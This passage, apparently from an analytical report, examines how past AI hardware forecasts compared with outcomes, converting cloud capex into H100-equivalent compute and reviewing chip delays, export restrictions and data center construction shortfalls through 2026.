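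AMD also compounded its first estimate correctly, since $30 billion growing at 50% a year reaches about $150 billion after four years. Within months, the company raised both the 2023 starting point, which multiplied the forecast by 1.5, and the growth rate, which multiplied it by about 1.65. A large part of the error was therefore in the estimated size of the market in 2023, the year then under way.

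AMD's new forecast seemed large in 2023, when Bloomberg ran the headline *AMD CEO Debuts Nvidia Chip Rival, Gives Eye-Popping Forecast*. But the forecast implied a 2025 market of only about $130 billion, roughly two-thirds of AMD's later figure for that year.

AMD's later estimates also rose less steadily than its headline figures. The $500 billion was for 2028, a year later than the $400 billion. With growth of 60% a year until then, the 2027 figure would be only about $313 billion, so AMD had raised its headline number while lowering its implied estimate for 2027. In November 2025, it spoke of more than $1 trillion by 2030, but according to CRN Asia's *AMD sees ‘very clear path’ to double-digit share*, this included CPUs and networking, so it can't be compared with the $500 billion. The real increase came in July 2026, when AMD forecast $1.4 trillion in 2030 for accelerators alone. Chief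 executive Lisa Su said the old figure now "looks conservative".

On the July 2026 path, the 2027 market is within 10% of the $400 billion forecast from December 2023. This comparison makes the old forecast look too accurate, because growth has probably been faster than the smooth path. Nvidia's data-center revenue had already reached an annual rate of $300 billion in early 2026, though that includes networking.

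### Suppliers that missed

Nvidia and TSMC are easy to remember because they succeeded, so a fair test should also include companies that expected a share of the boom and didn't get it. The clearest case is Intel, which sold an accelerator called Gaudi.

In July 2023, Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, described a "pipeline of opportunities" worth more than $1 billion, led by Gaudi. Reuters' *A year on, Intel's touted AI-chip deals have fallen short* (2024) reports that Intel hadn't yet secured enough supply from TSMC to meet that figure, according to two people. By January 2024, Intel was telling investors that deals worth more than $2 billion were possible. In April, Gelsinger forecast over $500 million of Gaudi revenue for the year, but he dropped that forecast at the end of October. Constellation Research's *Intel defends Gaudi 3 as it misses 2024 sales targets* reports that he said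 customers had adopted Gaudi more slowly than Intel expected.

Only Intel's $500 million target counts as a forecast, since a pipeline is a list of possible deals, and Intel told Reuters that no company converts all of its pipeline into revenue. Intel missed even that target in a year when Nvidia's data-center revenue more than doubled. Across companies, some AI hardware forecasts were too low and others, like Intel's, were too high.

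For a projection of total compute, dollars matter more than the number of companies. Intel's target was 0.4% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in fiscal 2025, so including Intel's miss barely changes the total. The capex forecasts mostly avoid this problem because Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were already the largest buyers before the boom, and their spending covers chips from both successful and unsuccessful suppliers.

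Choosing AI hardware as the subject also introduces a selection bias, and a more serious one, because people study these forecasts for their unusual outcome. *Experts' earning forecasts* found that, a year ahead, predicting no change in profits was slightly more accurate than the analysts' forecasts. For cloud capex in 2024, which rose by more than half, the same rule would have been even less accurate than the analysts. Someone who concluded from AI hardware that forecasts are usually too low would probably overestimate the next promising technology.

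Forecast errors varied even within the chip industry. A January 2024 forecast of total chip sales, which Bajarin also reviewed, was 2.3% too high for 2024 and 10.8% too low for 2025. Those errors are fairly small given how much of the growth in AI the forecast missed.

### Which errors should last

Forecasts that rely on Nvidia's guidance should keep coming in a few percent too low for as long as that guidance is cautious. Errors of this size matter little for projections that look years ahead.

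Analysts who revise their estimates slowly forecast too low while growth keeps beating expectations. If demand fell, the same habit would make their forecasts too high.

A forecaster who predicts a slowdown every year will be wrong every year until it comes, without gradually getting closer. A run of low forecasts is therefore little help in predicting when the run will end. By August 2026, analysts almost certainly knew that their forecasts had been too low. Kindig (2026) calculated in *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion* that planned spending for the year was more than 150% above initial estimates, and Goldman's strategists called the consensus for 2027 "likely too conservative", according to Barron's. If forecasters respond by assuming that growth will continue, they will lose the protection against a slowdown that their caution gave them.

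AMD and others now model inference explicitly, but forecasters may still underestimate how much demand it will create. In June 2025, when AMD was already attributing its $500 billion forecast to inference, analysts made an estimate for Nvidia's July 2026 quarter that they later had to raise by 52%. The new forecasts could also be too high if they rest on rapid adoption by businesses, which earlier forecasters overestimated.

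Forecasts now differ so much that some are likely to be badly wrong. AMD expects buyers to spend about $1.4 trillion on accelerators in 2030. Analysts' consensus, as charted by Vanguard, is that the largest cloud companies' total capex that year will be no more than $1.2 trillion. For both to be right, spending by other buyers would have to grow enormously.

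## How much of the spending became computing power

Most of the forecasts described so far, including AMD's $1.4 trillion forecast for 2030, are in dollars, and the amount of computing power a dollar buys changes each year. From 2023 to 2025, annual capex at the four largest cloud companies rose 2.7-fold, while the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each year rose about tenfold. A forecaster who had known the capex figures in advance but assumed that compute would grow at the same rate would still have forecast far too little compute.

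A simple identity connects the two:

H100e added = capex × share spent on AI servers ÷ server cost per H100e

The share of spending and the cost per H100e must cover the same equipment. If the share includes networking, the cost must include it too. The best public price estimates cover only AI chips, so the calculations below count only chips in both.

### The number of H100e sold

Epoch AI estimates AMD's chip sales from revenue and prices, as it does Nvidia's. Google doesn't report what it spends on its own chips, called TPUs, so Epoch AI starts from the AI revenue of Broadcom, which helps design them and places the manufacturing orders. It estimates how much of that revenue came from Google and divides that amount by a price calculated from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium2 chip, it relies mainly on the company's statement in February 2026 that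 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million a month earlier, based on the size of Amazon's data centers.

The table adds up the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI made in January 2026, with Trainium2 lowered to match Amazon's figure. The end-2025 stock comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and sales for 2025 are the difference between the last two stocks.

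| Year | H100e sold during the year | H100e sold since the start of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 million | 0.3 million |
| 2023 | 1.3 million | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 5.2 million | 6.7 million |
| 2025 | about 13 million | about 20 million |

Not all of these chips were running yet. The total of roughly 15 million that Epoch AI published in January 2026 was lower mainly because its Nvidia data stopped in October 2025.

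The early stock figures are too low because they leave out chips sold before 2022. In Epoch AI's older series, which covers only Nvidia, those chips provided about a fifth of the computing power in use at the end of 2023, but less than a tenth a year later. The growth in sales from 2023 to 2024 is also somewhat exaggerated, since the data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024. Counting only Nvidia and Google, sales grew 3.1-fold that year instead of fourfold.

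In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Its earlier estimate was 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The two estimates are compatible because the earlier one fitted a single growth rate to the whole period, averaging the 2023 surge with the slower growth that followed. The slowdown was already visible in the January data, where quarterly sales grew 2.6 times a year from the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025.

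The choice of growth rate matters a great deal for projections, because over three years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies quarterly sales by 36, while 2.5 times a year multiplies them by 16. The lower rate seems the better starting point, because the 2023 surge began from a very small base and coincided with the arrival of the H100. Epoch AI also found some signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

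### What an H100e costs

Nvidia's compute revenue, which excludes networking, was about $31,000 per H100e sold in fiscal 2024, $28,000 in fiscal 2025 and $18,000 in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. Epoch AI used price estimates to work out the chip counts, so these figures aren't independent evidence of prices. But the estimates draw on press reports, analysts and Nvidia's disclosures, and the fall is too large for plausible errors to explain.

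Most of the fall in the price of computing power came from a new generation of chips, Blackwell. Epoch AI puts the average price of an H100 or its successor, the H200, at about $30,700 in 2023 and $25,600 in 2025. A Blackwell B200 costs about $37,000 but performs 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so each H100-equivalent (H100e) of computing power costs about $14,600.

Profit margins affect the cost just as much. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and most of the rest of its price is Nvidia's gross profit. Google pays Broadcom roughly $4,100 for a TPU v6e, which has almost as much computing power as an H100, and Amazon pays about $4,000 for a Trainium2, which has two-thirds as much. By these estimates, an H100e costs Google about $4,400 and Amazon about $6,000. A cloud company that shifts its budget from Nvidia to its own chips can therefore add much more compute, at least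 as measured in H100e, without raising its capex.

Servers and networking add to the cost of either kind of chip. According to one breakdown cited by Epoch AI, a complete server with eight H100s sells for about 38% more than the chips inside it. Networking made up 18% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in fiscal 2024, 11% in fiscal 2025 and 16% in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, so even year-to-year changes in total data-center revenue are an imperfect guide to changes in chip sales.

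Buildings, cooling and power equipment add to the cost of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion in total for roughly 700,000 H100e, or $50,000 per H100e. The site's Trainium2 chips would account for only about an eighth of the total. That share seems very small, so the $35 billion estimate may be too high, but it shows how far the full cost of a site can exceed the price of its chips.

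### Working the identity for 2023 to 2025

Cloud companies don't report how much of their capex goes to AI chips, so the share has to be estimated from sellers' data. According to Epoch AI, around half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips in 2023–2025 came from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. The table adds half of Nvidia's compute revenue to the estimated cost of TPUs and Trainium2 chips. The ranges show the results if these companies accounted for 40% or 60% of Nvidia's compute revenue instead.

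| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the four companies, $bn | 155 | 251 | 416 |
| Spending on AI chips, $bn | 22 (19–26) | 60 (50–71) | 97 (81–114) |
| Share of capex | 14% (12–17%) | 24% (20–28%) | 23% (20–27%) |
| Average cost per H100e | $27,000 | $22,000 | $13,000 |
| H100e added, millions | 0.8 (0.7–0.9) | 2.8 (2.4–3.1) | 7.7 (6.8–8.6) |

For 2025, for example, $416 billion × 23.4% ÷ $12,600 gives 7.7 million H100e.

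Several of these inputs are rough. Nvidia's sales follow its fiscal year, and its compute revenue for the last quarter of fiscal 2026 is estimated from total data-center revenue. Chip spending includes Oracle's purchases, but total capex excludes Oracle's, so the share is slightly too high. The ranges don't include the uncertainty in chip prices.

The H100e figures are probably too low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that the same five companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, which would be about 14 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. The central estimates in the table add up to 11 million, and the upper ends of the ranges add up to less than 13 million.

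The trend is more reliable than the levels. From 2023 to 2025, capex rose 2.7-fold, the share spent on AI chips rose 1.6-fold, and each dollar spent on chips bought 2.2 times as much computing power. Together, these increases multiplied the compute added each year by more than nine. The entire rise in the share came in 2024, when AI chips went from a small part of these companies' budgets to about a quarter. The cost per H100e fell most in 2025, when Blackwell replaced the H100 and Google's newer TPUs arrived in volume.

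The identity also converts the capex surprise into compute. In 2025, the four companies spent about $115 billion more than they would have if spending had grown 20%, as analysts expected. At that year's average share and cost, the extra money would have bought about 2.1 million H100e. The real number could well be lower, because chips were scarce and some of the money went into buildings that would not hold chips until later years.

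### More chips, better chips or higher prices

Epoch AI's data separate the number of Nvidia chips sold from the power of each chip. The last column uses a fixed price for each chip model, so it shows only the shift toward more expensive ones.

| Change in Nvidia's sales | Chips sold | H100e per chip | Total H100e | Average price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | × 1.7 | × 2.4 | × 4.1 | × 1.8 |
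| 2023 to 2024 | × 3.0 | × 1.0 | × 3.0 | × 1.0 |
| First three quarters of 2024 to the same quarters of 2025 | × 1.2 | × 2.3 | × 2.9 | × 1.5 |

The computing power Nvidia sold grew in 2023 mainly because the H100 replaced the A100, which was less than a third as powerful, and partly because Nvidia sold more chips. In 2024, almost all of the growth came from selling more chips. In 2025, most of it again came from better chips. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, the versions of Blackwell sold with a companion processor, made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, although Blackwell had gone on sale only in late 2024.

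Part of the improvement in 2025 came from the decline of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made much less powerful to comply with US export rules for China. H20s were about a quarter of the chips Nvidia sold in 2024. Excluding H20s, the number of chips sold rose 1.4-fold in the first three quarters of 2025, and computing power per chip rose 2.1-fold.

Google's TPUs show the effect of better chips even more clearly. Over the same three quarters, the number of TPUs produced rose by about 30% and Google's estimated spending on them by about 60%, but their total computing power more than quadrupled. Someone following Alphabet's capex would have seen very little of that increase.

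These figures break down all of the growth, rather than just the part that analysts failed to forecast. Analysts in January 2023 already knew that the H100 was more powerful and more expensive than the A100, and Nvidia's chief executive gave a price range for Blackwell in March 2024. The surprise was probably how many chips customers would buy, particularly in 2023 and 2024. By early 2025, analysts were forecasting Nvidia's data-center revenue to within 3%, so little of the growth was still unexpected.

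Over longer periods, adding chips and improving them have contributed about equally to growth in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in the leading systems and the performance of each chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, while hardware costs grew 1.9-fold. Computing power per dollar therefore improved by about 35% a year, close to the 30% that Epoch AI gives for AI chips in general. The improvement in 2025 was unusually large compared with these rates.

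Higher prices for the same hardware seem to have contributed little to the spending surprises before 2026. The estimated price of an H100 fell each year from 2023 to 2025, and Blackwell's higher price came with a much larger increase in performance.

### Component prices in 2026

On April 29, 2026, Microsoft said it expected to invest roughly $190 billion in calendar 2026, including about $25 billion due to higher component prices. For the quarter ending in June, it expected capital expenditures of over $40 billion and attributed roughly $5 billion of the increase from the previous quarter to those higher prices. SiliconANGLE (2026) linked the $25 billion to memory chips and other data-center components.

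Analysts had expected $154.6 billion for the year, according to SiliconANGLE, so Microsoft's new plan had a forecast ratio of 1.23. Without the $25 billion for higher prices, the ratio would have been 1.07. Analysts may already have allowed for some price increases, in which case the planned amount of equipment exceeded their expectations by more than 7%. Even so, higher prices could account for most of the large upward revision. They also account for about a third of Microsoft's planned $72 billion increase over its 2025 capex. Microsoft's later cut to $175 billion reflected only the change in lease accounting.

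Around the same time, Meta (2026) raised its capex range for the year from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. It attributed the increase mainly to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, to additional data center costs for future years. Most of that $10 billion increase will therefore add no computing power in 2026, nor will the part of Amazon's later increase that covers higher memory prices.

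Microsoft's figures allow a rough estimate of the price increase. In the quarter that ended in March 2026, about two-thirds of its capex went to short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. At that share, about $127 billion of the full year's $190 billion would go to such equipment. If the entire $25 billion increase fell on this equipment, it would otherwise have cost $102 billion, so the increase would be about 25%. That would cancel most of the usual 30% annual improvement in the computing power a dollar of AI chips buys. The estimate is probably pessimistic for AI compute, because part of the increase will have fallen on memory and storage for ordinary servers.

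A rise in memory prices can raise the price of an AI chip by more than the added cost of the memory. High-bandwidth memory generally costs $10–20 per gigabyte, and an H200 has 141 gigabytes. If the memory price went from $15 to $30 per gigabyte, the chip would cost about $2,100 more to make. To keep a 75% gross margin, the seller would have to raise the chip's price by four times that amount, or about $8,500. This example is hypothetical, and Nvidia could accept a lower margin instead.

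Compute is still growing. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. But a capex increase in 2026 is weaker evidence of more compute than one of the same size was in 2024, and a forecaster would need to know how much of it was due to higher prices.

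Bajarin forecasts that prices will rise faster than volumes across the whole chip industry. In the midpoint scenario from July 2026, unit sales rise by only 25–30% between 2025 and 2028, while the average price rises by nearly 185%, from about $0.75 to more than $2.10, so revenue grows by about 260%. Bajarin attributes this to AI demand, which gives suppliers more pricing power than earlier forecasts, including the firm's own, had assumed.

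Most of the period this forecast covers is still to come. It can't be applied directly to H100e, because the average includes billions of cheap chips for cars and appliances. The average price would rise even without inflation if the industry made more large AI processors, just as Nvidia's average price rose in 2025 while the cost of computing power fell. If Bajarin is right, though, chip revenue will become a much worse guide to the quantity of hardware than it was before 2026.

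### What H100e leaves out

H100e counts only operations per second, but running an AI model also depends on how much memory a chip has, how fast that memory delivers data, and how quickly chips exchange data with one another. An H200 therefore counts as one H100e, even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. Nvidia's B300 counts the same as a B200 despite having about 100 gigabytes more, and that extra memory is probably the main reason it costs more.

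The H20 is a more extreme example. It counts as 0.15 H100e, yet Chinese buyers paid around $12,000 for one. That comes to $80,000 per H100e, more than three times the cost of an H100. Export controls had left them with few alternatives, which surely explains part of the price. They may also have been paying for qualities that a count of operations doesn't capture.

In November 2026, Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Epoch AI combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power. H100e therefore understated that year's growth in capacity to run agents by a factor of almost 1.8.

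The size of that gap depends on the task, and one year of data can't establish a trend. The same correction may not apply to training, which puts different demands on the hardware. The index suggests that some of the extra money spent on memory improved AI systems in ways that H100e doesn't measure. That applies to chips with more or faster memory, but not to the price increases of 2026, when companies paid more for the same components.

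## Delays and shortfalls in the same years

Chip delays were common even while Nvidia's revenue and the cloud companies' spending were beating forecasts. Some chips reached the market later than Nvidia had planned, and others had to wait for a building or for power after they were sold. Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 counts chips from the date of purchase, so it includes any that were still waiting.

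### Blackwell's late start

In May 2024, Huang expected Blackwell to start shipping in the quarter that ended in July and to ramp up in the next one, according to Quartz. In early August, The Information reported that design flaws would delay the chips by three months or more. Data Center Dynamics, citing that report, wrote that Google had already ordered more than 400,000 chips of the GB200 version, Meta had placed a $10 billion order, and Microsoft expected to have 55,000–65,000 ready for OpenAI by the first quarter of 2025. A large cluster usually takes three months to get running after the chips arrive, so the delay ruled out Microsoft's expected date.

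Nvidia confirmed a production problem on August 28. It had changed the chip's mask, the stencil that prints circuits onto the wafer, so that more of the chips on each wafer would work. Colette Kress, the finance chief, said that samples had gone to customers on time but that volume production would begin only in the quarter from November 2024 to January 2025 (The Next Platform, 2024). That was one quarter later than Nvidia had planned in May. But Nvidia had also made a looser promise to begin shipping in the second half of 2024, and Fortune (2024) noted that the new date still just met it.

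The delay hardly affected Nvidia's revenue, which beat guidance by 8% in the October 2024 quarter, because customers kept buying the older Hopper chips. But those chips provided less computing power for the money. At Epoch AI's average prices for 2025, $10 billion buys about 390,000 H100e of Hopper chips or 685,000 H100e of Blackwell B200s, so a customer who settled for Hopper because Blackwell wasn't ready got about 43% less computing power. Some customers probably bought Hopper chips in addition to the Blackwells they had ordered, so the total loss was surely smaller than that percentage suggests.

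Nvidia quickly made up the lost time. By the April 2025 quarter, Blackwell sales had grown faster than those of any earlier Nvidia product, according to RTTNews' *NVIDIA Stock Gains On Q1 Results; Sees $8 Bln China Impact*.

The GB200 also caused problems after it left the factory. Nvidia sells it mainly in liquid-cooled racks of 72 chips, which need far more power and cooling than ordinary servers, so a change to the rack can force changes to the building. Core Scientific, a data-center developer, gave redesign work connected with the GB200 as one reason for delays in early 2025, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The article says such problems were well known among smaller AI cloud companies, but it doesn't estimate how much computing power they delayed.

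### H20 chips barred from China

Nvidia's largest write-off of the period resulted from an export restriction, not a delay. On April 9, 2025, the US government told the company that it would need a license to sell the H20, its deliberately weakened chip, in China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for supplies it had committed to buy. The company had first expected to lose $5.5 billion, but it reused about $1 billion of materials, according to Fortune (2025). Selling the remaining H20s cheaply elsewhere might have reduced sales of its better chips.

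Nvidia had the chips ready, but the government's export rules blocked their sale. Records of late factories and buildings don't help a forecaster predict export rules, so a discount for delays can't account for this kind of loss.

The ban also took a much larger share of Nvidia's data-center revenue than of the world's new computing power. At $12,000 per chip, the roughly $10.5 billion of sales that Nvidia lost over two quarters comes to 875,000 H20s, or about 130,000 H100e if each H20 counts as 0.15. That is 1% of the computing power sold worldwide in 2025, while $10.5 billion is about 5% of Nvidia's data-center revenue for that fiscal year. Converting to H100e probably understates the H20's usefulness, but not by enough to make the loss a large part of the world total.

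### Late data centers

Core Scientific, a former cryptocurrency miner, builds data centers for the cloud company CoreWeave. In late 2024, it planned to begin handing over powered space by the middle of 2025 at several sites, including Denton, Texas. A few months later, it reported permitting problems and set a new target of 250 megawatts by the end of 2025. It then blamed weather and construction for further delays, and Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer contributed. Satellite images from October 29, 2025 show that several Denton buildings still had no chillers, the machines that remove heat from the cooling water, so the company clearly could not meet the target.

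Epoch AI estimates that the Denton site had about 40,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and 130,000 by late February 2026. In June, it expected the site to have 250,000 by the end of that month. For sites like this one, Epoch AI thinks there is an 80% chance that its dates are within six months of the true ones.

In November 2025, CoreWeave chief executive Michael Intrator told investors that an outside developer was behind schedule. The company repeatedly declined to name the developer, according to Bisnow. Longport reports that the late item was the "power shell", meaning the building and its electricity supply. CoreWeave lowered its 2025 revenue guidance from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion, a cut of 3% at the midpoint (Fortune, 2025). It also lowered its capex guidance from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, or about 40% at the midpoint, according to Asianet Newsable. The affected customer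 accepted a later schedule, and the contract kept its full value. The delay reduced CoreWeave's capex for 2025, as late projects had reduced Meta's in 2023, and pushed the spending into 2026, when CoreWeave expected to spend more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Longport.

Nebius, another AI cloud company, had similar trouble in New Jersey, where a developer called DataOne is building it a 300-megawatt campus. In March 2025, DataOne promised 25 megawatts by July, 50 by September and 100 by the end of the year. It had never built a data center in the United States, and it planned to save time with factory-made parts. The walls went up very quickly, but some suppliers delivered late, and installing the power and cooling equipment took much longer. SemiAnalysis estimated that only about 25 megawatts were running in mid-December. The first 50 megawatts were complete in January or February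 2026, 10 or 11 months after the announcement. That is still very fast for the industry, so DataOne missed its schedule mostly because the schedule was unrealistic.

The 2026 dates for two larger OpenAI sites look doubtful. Oracle's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is due in the second half of the year with 1.4 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware reported that images from early April showed six cleared plots but real progress on only one. SynMax, which tracks construction by satellite, thought that one building might open by the end of 2026 but that 2027 was more realistic. The companies involved denied any delay.

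The other site, in New Mexico, depends on a gas pipeline that has not been built. In March 2026 the state refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. In June Oracle still expected to hand over the site in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects it to have no power before 2029.

| Project | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips | First shipments in the quarter ending July 2024, ramp in the next | Samples in the quarter ending July 2024, ramp from the quarter ending January 2025 |
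| New Jersey, first 25 MW | July 2025 | About October 2025 |
| New Jersey, 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 |
| New Jersey, 100 MW | End of 2025 | About 25 MW running in mid-December |
| Core Scientific's 250 MW for CoreWeave | End of 2025 | Out of reach by late October; Denton ended the year with about 40,000 H100e |
| Shackelford County, 1.4 GW | Second half of 2026 | One building by year-end at best (estimate from April 2026) |
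| New Mexico campus | End of 2026 | First power in 2029 (estimate from June 2026) |

Researchers choose such cases because something went wrong, so the cases can't show how late a typical project was, but they do show what delayed these projects. In both Texas and New Jersey, the last thing missing was cooling equipment, so a building that looks finished can be months away from running any chips.

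### Chips sold and chips running

A buyer orders accelerators many months before it knows exactly when the data center will be ready. If the chips arrive first, they count as sold but do no computing.

Idle chips can't be counted from Epoch AI's totals, because the totals leave out many data centers. At the end of March 2026, the data centers it tracked held 5.2 million operating H100e, while 20.2 million had been sold by the end of 2025. Most of the other 15 million were in use at sites it hadn't found. Epoch AI looks mainly for the largest sites and had found only about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the time. By September, after adding more sites, it covered an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

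Epoch AI assumes that chips start running three months after sale. Sales are growing so fast that even this short wait leaves many chips out of use at any given time. If quarterly sales grew steadily by a factor of 2.5 a year in 2025, about 34% of the year's 13 million H100e were sold in the last quarter and would not yet have been running at the end of the year.

| Average wait after sale | H100e not yet running at the end of 2025 | Share of all H100e sold | H100e running |
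|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 4.4 million | 22% | 15.8 million |
| Six months | 8.0 million | 39% | 12.2 million |

Three extra months of waiting would have cut operating compute by more than a fifth without changing Nvidia's sales. Neither waiting time was measured, and there is no good public evidence on which is more accurate. CoreWeave's lower capex suggests that some buyers postpone purchases when a building is late, which would reduce the number of chips in storage.

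Chips can also stop running after a site has opened. In January 2026, winter weather damaged the liquid cooling at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, and took the data centers there offline for a few days, according to PowerStack. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had about 250,000 H100e at the time.

### The dispute over 2026

The data firm Sightline Climate found that 26% of the 110 large data centers due to open in 2025 were late, and that developers quietly changed the dates of another 10%, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that nearly 6 gigawatts of capacity still opened that year, a record.

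Sightline Climate (2026) tracked 777 planned data centers of more than 50 megawatts each, totaling 190 gigawatts. At least 16 gigawatts were due in 2026, but only about 5 were under construction. The other 11 gigawatts had only been announced, and construction typically takes 12–18 months. Sightline concluded that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 was unlikely to open on time.

That would still leave 8 to 11 gigawatts, a third to nearly 90% more than in 2025. Sightline analyst Olivia Wang told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat the record, but the headlines were much gloomier. In April, Bloomberg cited Sightline's figures for the United States, where about 12 gigawatts were due and 5 were under construction. Other outlets soon reported that half of the year's data centers were delayed or canceled. Sightline had found only nine cancellations by February, according to Latitude Media.

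Of the 21.5 gigawatts due in 2027, only 6.3 were under construction, according to Bloomberg coverage described in CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026). This gap is weaker evidence of trouble than it seems, because a data center that takes 12–18 months to build and is due in late 2027 didn't need to be under construction in April 2026.

Knuhtsen and colleagues replied for SemiAnalysis in June. Over the previous six months, the firm's forecast of end-2026 capacity at the hyperscalers' own North American sites had changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for rented data centers by less than 5%. The firm argued that Sightline counts mostly large, publicly announced projects, many from developers with no financing, grid agreement or equipment on order, and that it misses a lot of real construction, since the two biggest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 gigawatts.

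One of its examples is a Texas project called Cloudburst. The developer announced 1.2 gigawatts but planned to open only a first 50-megawatt building in 2026, and construction of that building hadn't begun by June. Some public lists count the full 1.2 gigawatts as due in 2026. The project is 1,200 megawatts late by that count, but it may be only 50 megawatts behind the developer's schedule.

Announcements that come to nothing can greatly raise a list's delay rate. Suppose companies are seriously building 10 gigawatts and finish 9 on time. On a list of only those projects, 10% of capacity is late. If the list also includes 6 gigawatts of announcements that come to nothing, 7 of the 16 gigawatts are late, or 44%. The capacity finished on time is 9 gigawatts in both cases, so a delay rate taken from one list can't be applied to another.

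A cancellation doesn't always reduce total planned capacity. In early 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand the Abilene campus from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts. By June, Epoch AI listed Microsoft as the owner and user of an expansion there, with about 740,000 H100 equivalents expected by September 2027.

SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* disputes an optimistic SemiAnalysis forecast that 21 gigawatts would open in the United States in 2026. SynMax treats land clearing as the first reliable sign that a project is real. About 2 of the 21 gigawatts hadn't reached that stage, and several more would have to open earlier than SynMax's median estimates. SynMax also found that projects already under construction were on schedule and that most delays came before building began. That finding is hard to reconcile with its warning in the spring that about 40%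 of sites were at risk of delay.

| Estimate for 2026 | Area | Due or forecast, GW | Under construction, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate, February | World | At least 16 due | About 5 |
| Sightline Climate, as reported in April | United States | About 12 due | About 5 |
| Jefferies | United States | 24 due | 12 |
| SemiAnalysis | United States | 21 forecast | – |
| SynMax | United States | 14–16 forecast | – |

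The Jefferies figures come from a note by the investment bank, as reported by The Register. SynMax's supposedly pessimistic forecast is higher than the total for Sightline's US list, so most of the public argument was about which projects to count. The disagreement between SynMax and SemiAnalysis is more serious because they differ by 5 to 7 gigawatts even though both track physical construction.

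Both companies also sell this kind of data, and their articles advertise it. A forecast that moves by 1% in six months is stable but not necessarily right. SemiAnalysis also says it "successfully predicted" that CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of 2026, but in June this could only mean that its forecast agreed with CoreWeave's own guidance. Repetition in the press adds little support. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed the same figures, 777 sites and 16 and 5 gigawatts, to a firm called Currence.

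Historically, about 72% of data centers due within the next four quarters opened on time, and the share was lower for those due later, according to the American Public Power Association. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that only 50–60% of capacity due in the next one to two years will be on time. It also forecasts that American data centers' power demand will rise from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 in 2027. Demand can grow this fast despite widespread delays if enough capacity is planned.

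As of early December, there is no full count for 2026, and the partial evidence is mixed. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reported that data center capacity in the main American markets reached 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of the year, while the vacancy rate fell to 1.4%. Buildings filled up, but these figures don't measure how many opened on schedule. In late September, Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reported that shortages of skilled workers and equipment, along with local opposition, were threatening even projects backed by big technology companies.

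### The largest sites

While individual projects slipped, the biggest data centers grew quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. The record rose from about 80,000 H100 equivalents at a Google site in Nebraska to about 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. The trend comes from only about ten data points. When Epoch AI varied them at random within their likely errors, most results fell between factors of 2.3 and 5.1 a year.

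Part of this growth came from better chips. The record for power capacity at a single site doubled only every ten months, or grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year.

The record for the largest AI site can keep growing on trend even when many projects are late, because it depends only on whichever site is ahead. xAI's Colossus 1, Amazon's New Carlisle, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus all held the record at some point. Suppose five companies each plan a site that would break it, and each site has a 50% chance of opening on schedule. If their delays are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one opens on time, even though half would be late on average. The record is therefore good evidence that the leading AI developers could get a very large site when they needed one, but it reveals little about the thousands of smaller installations that make up most of the world's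 AI computing power.

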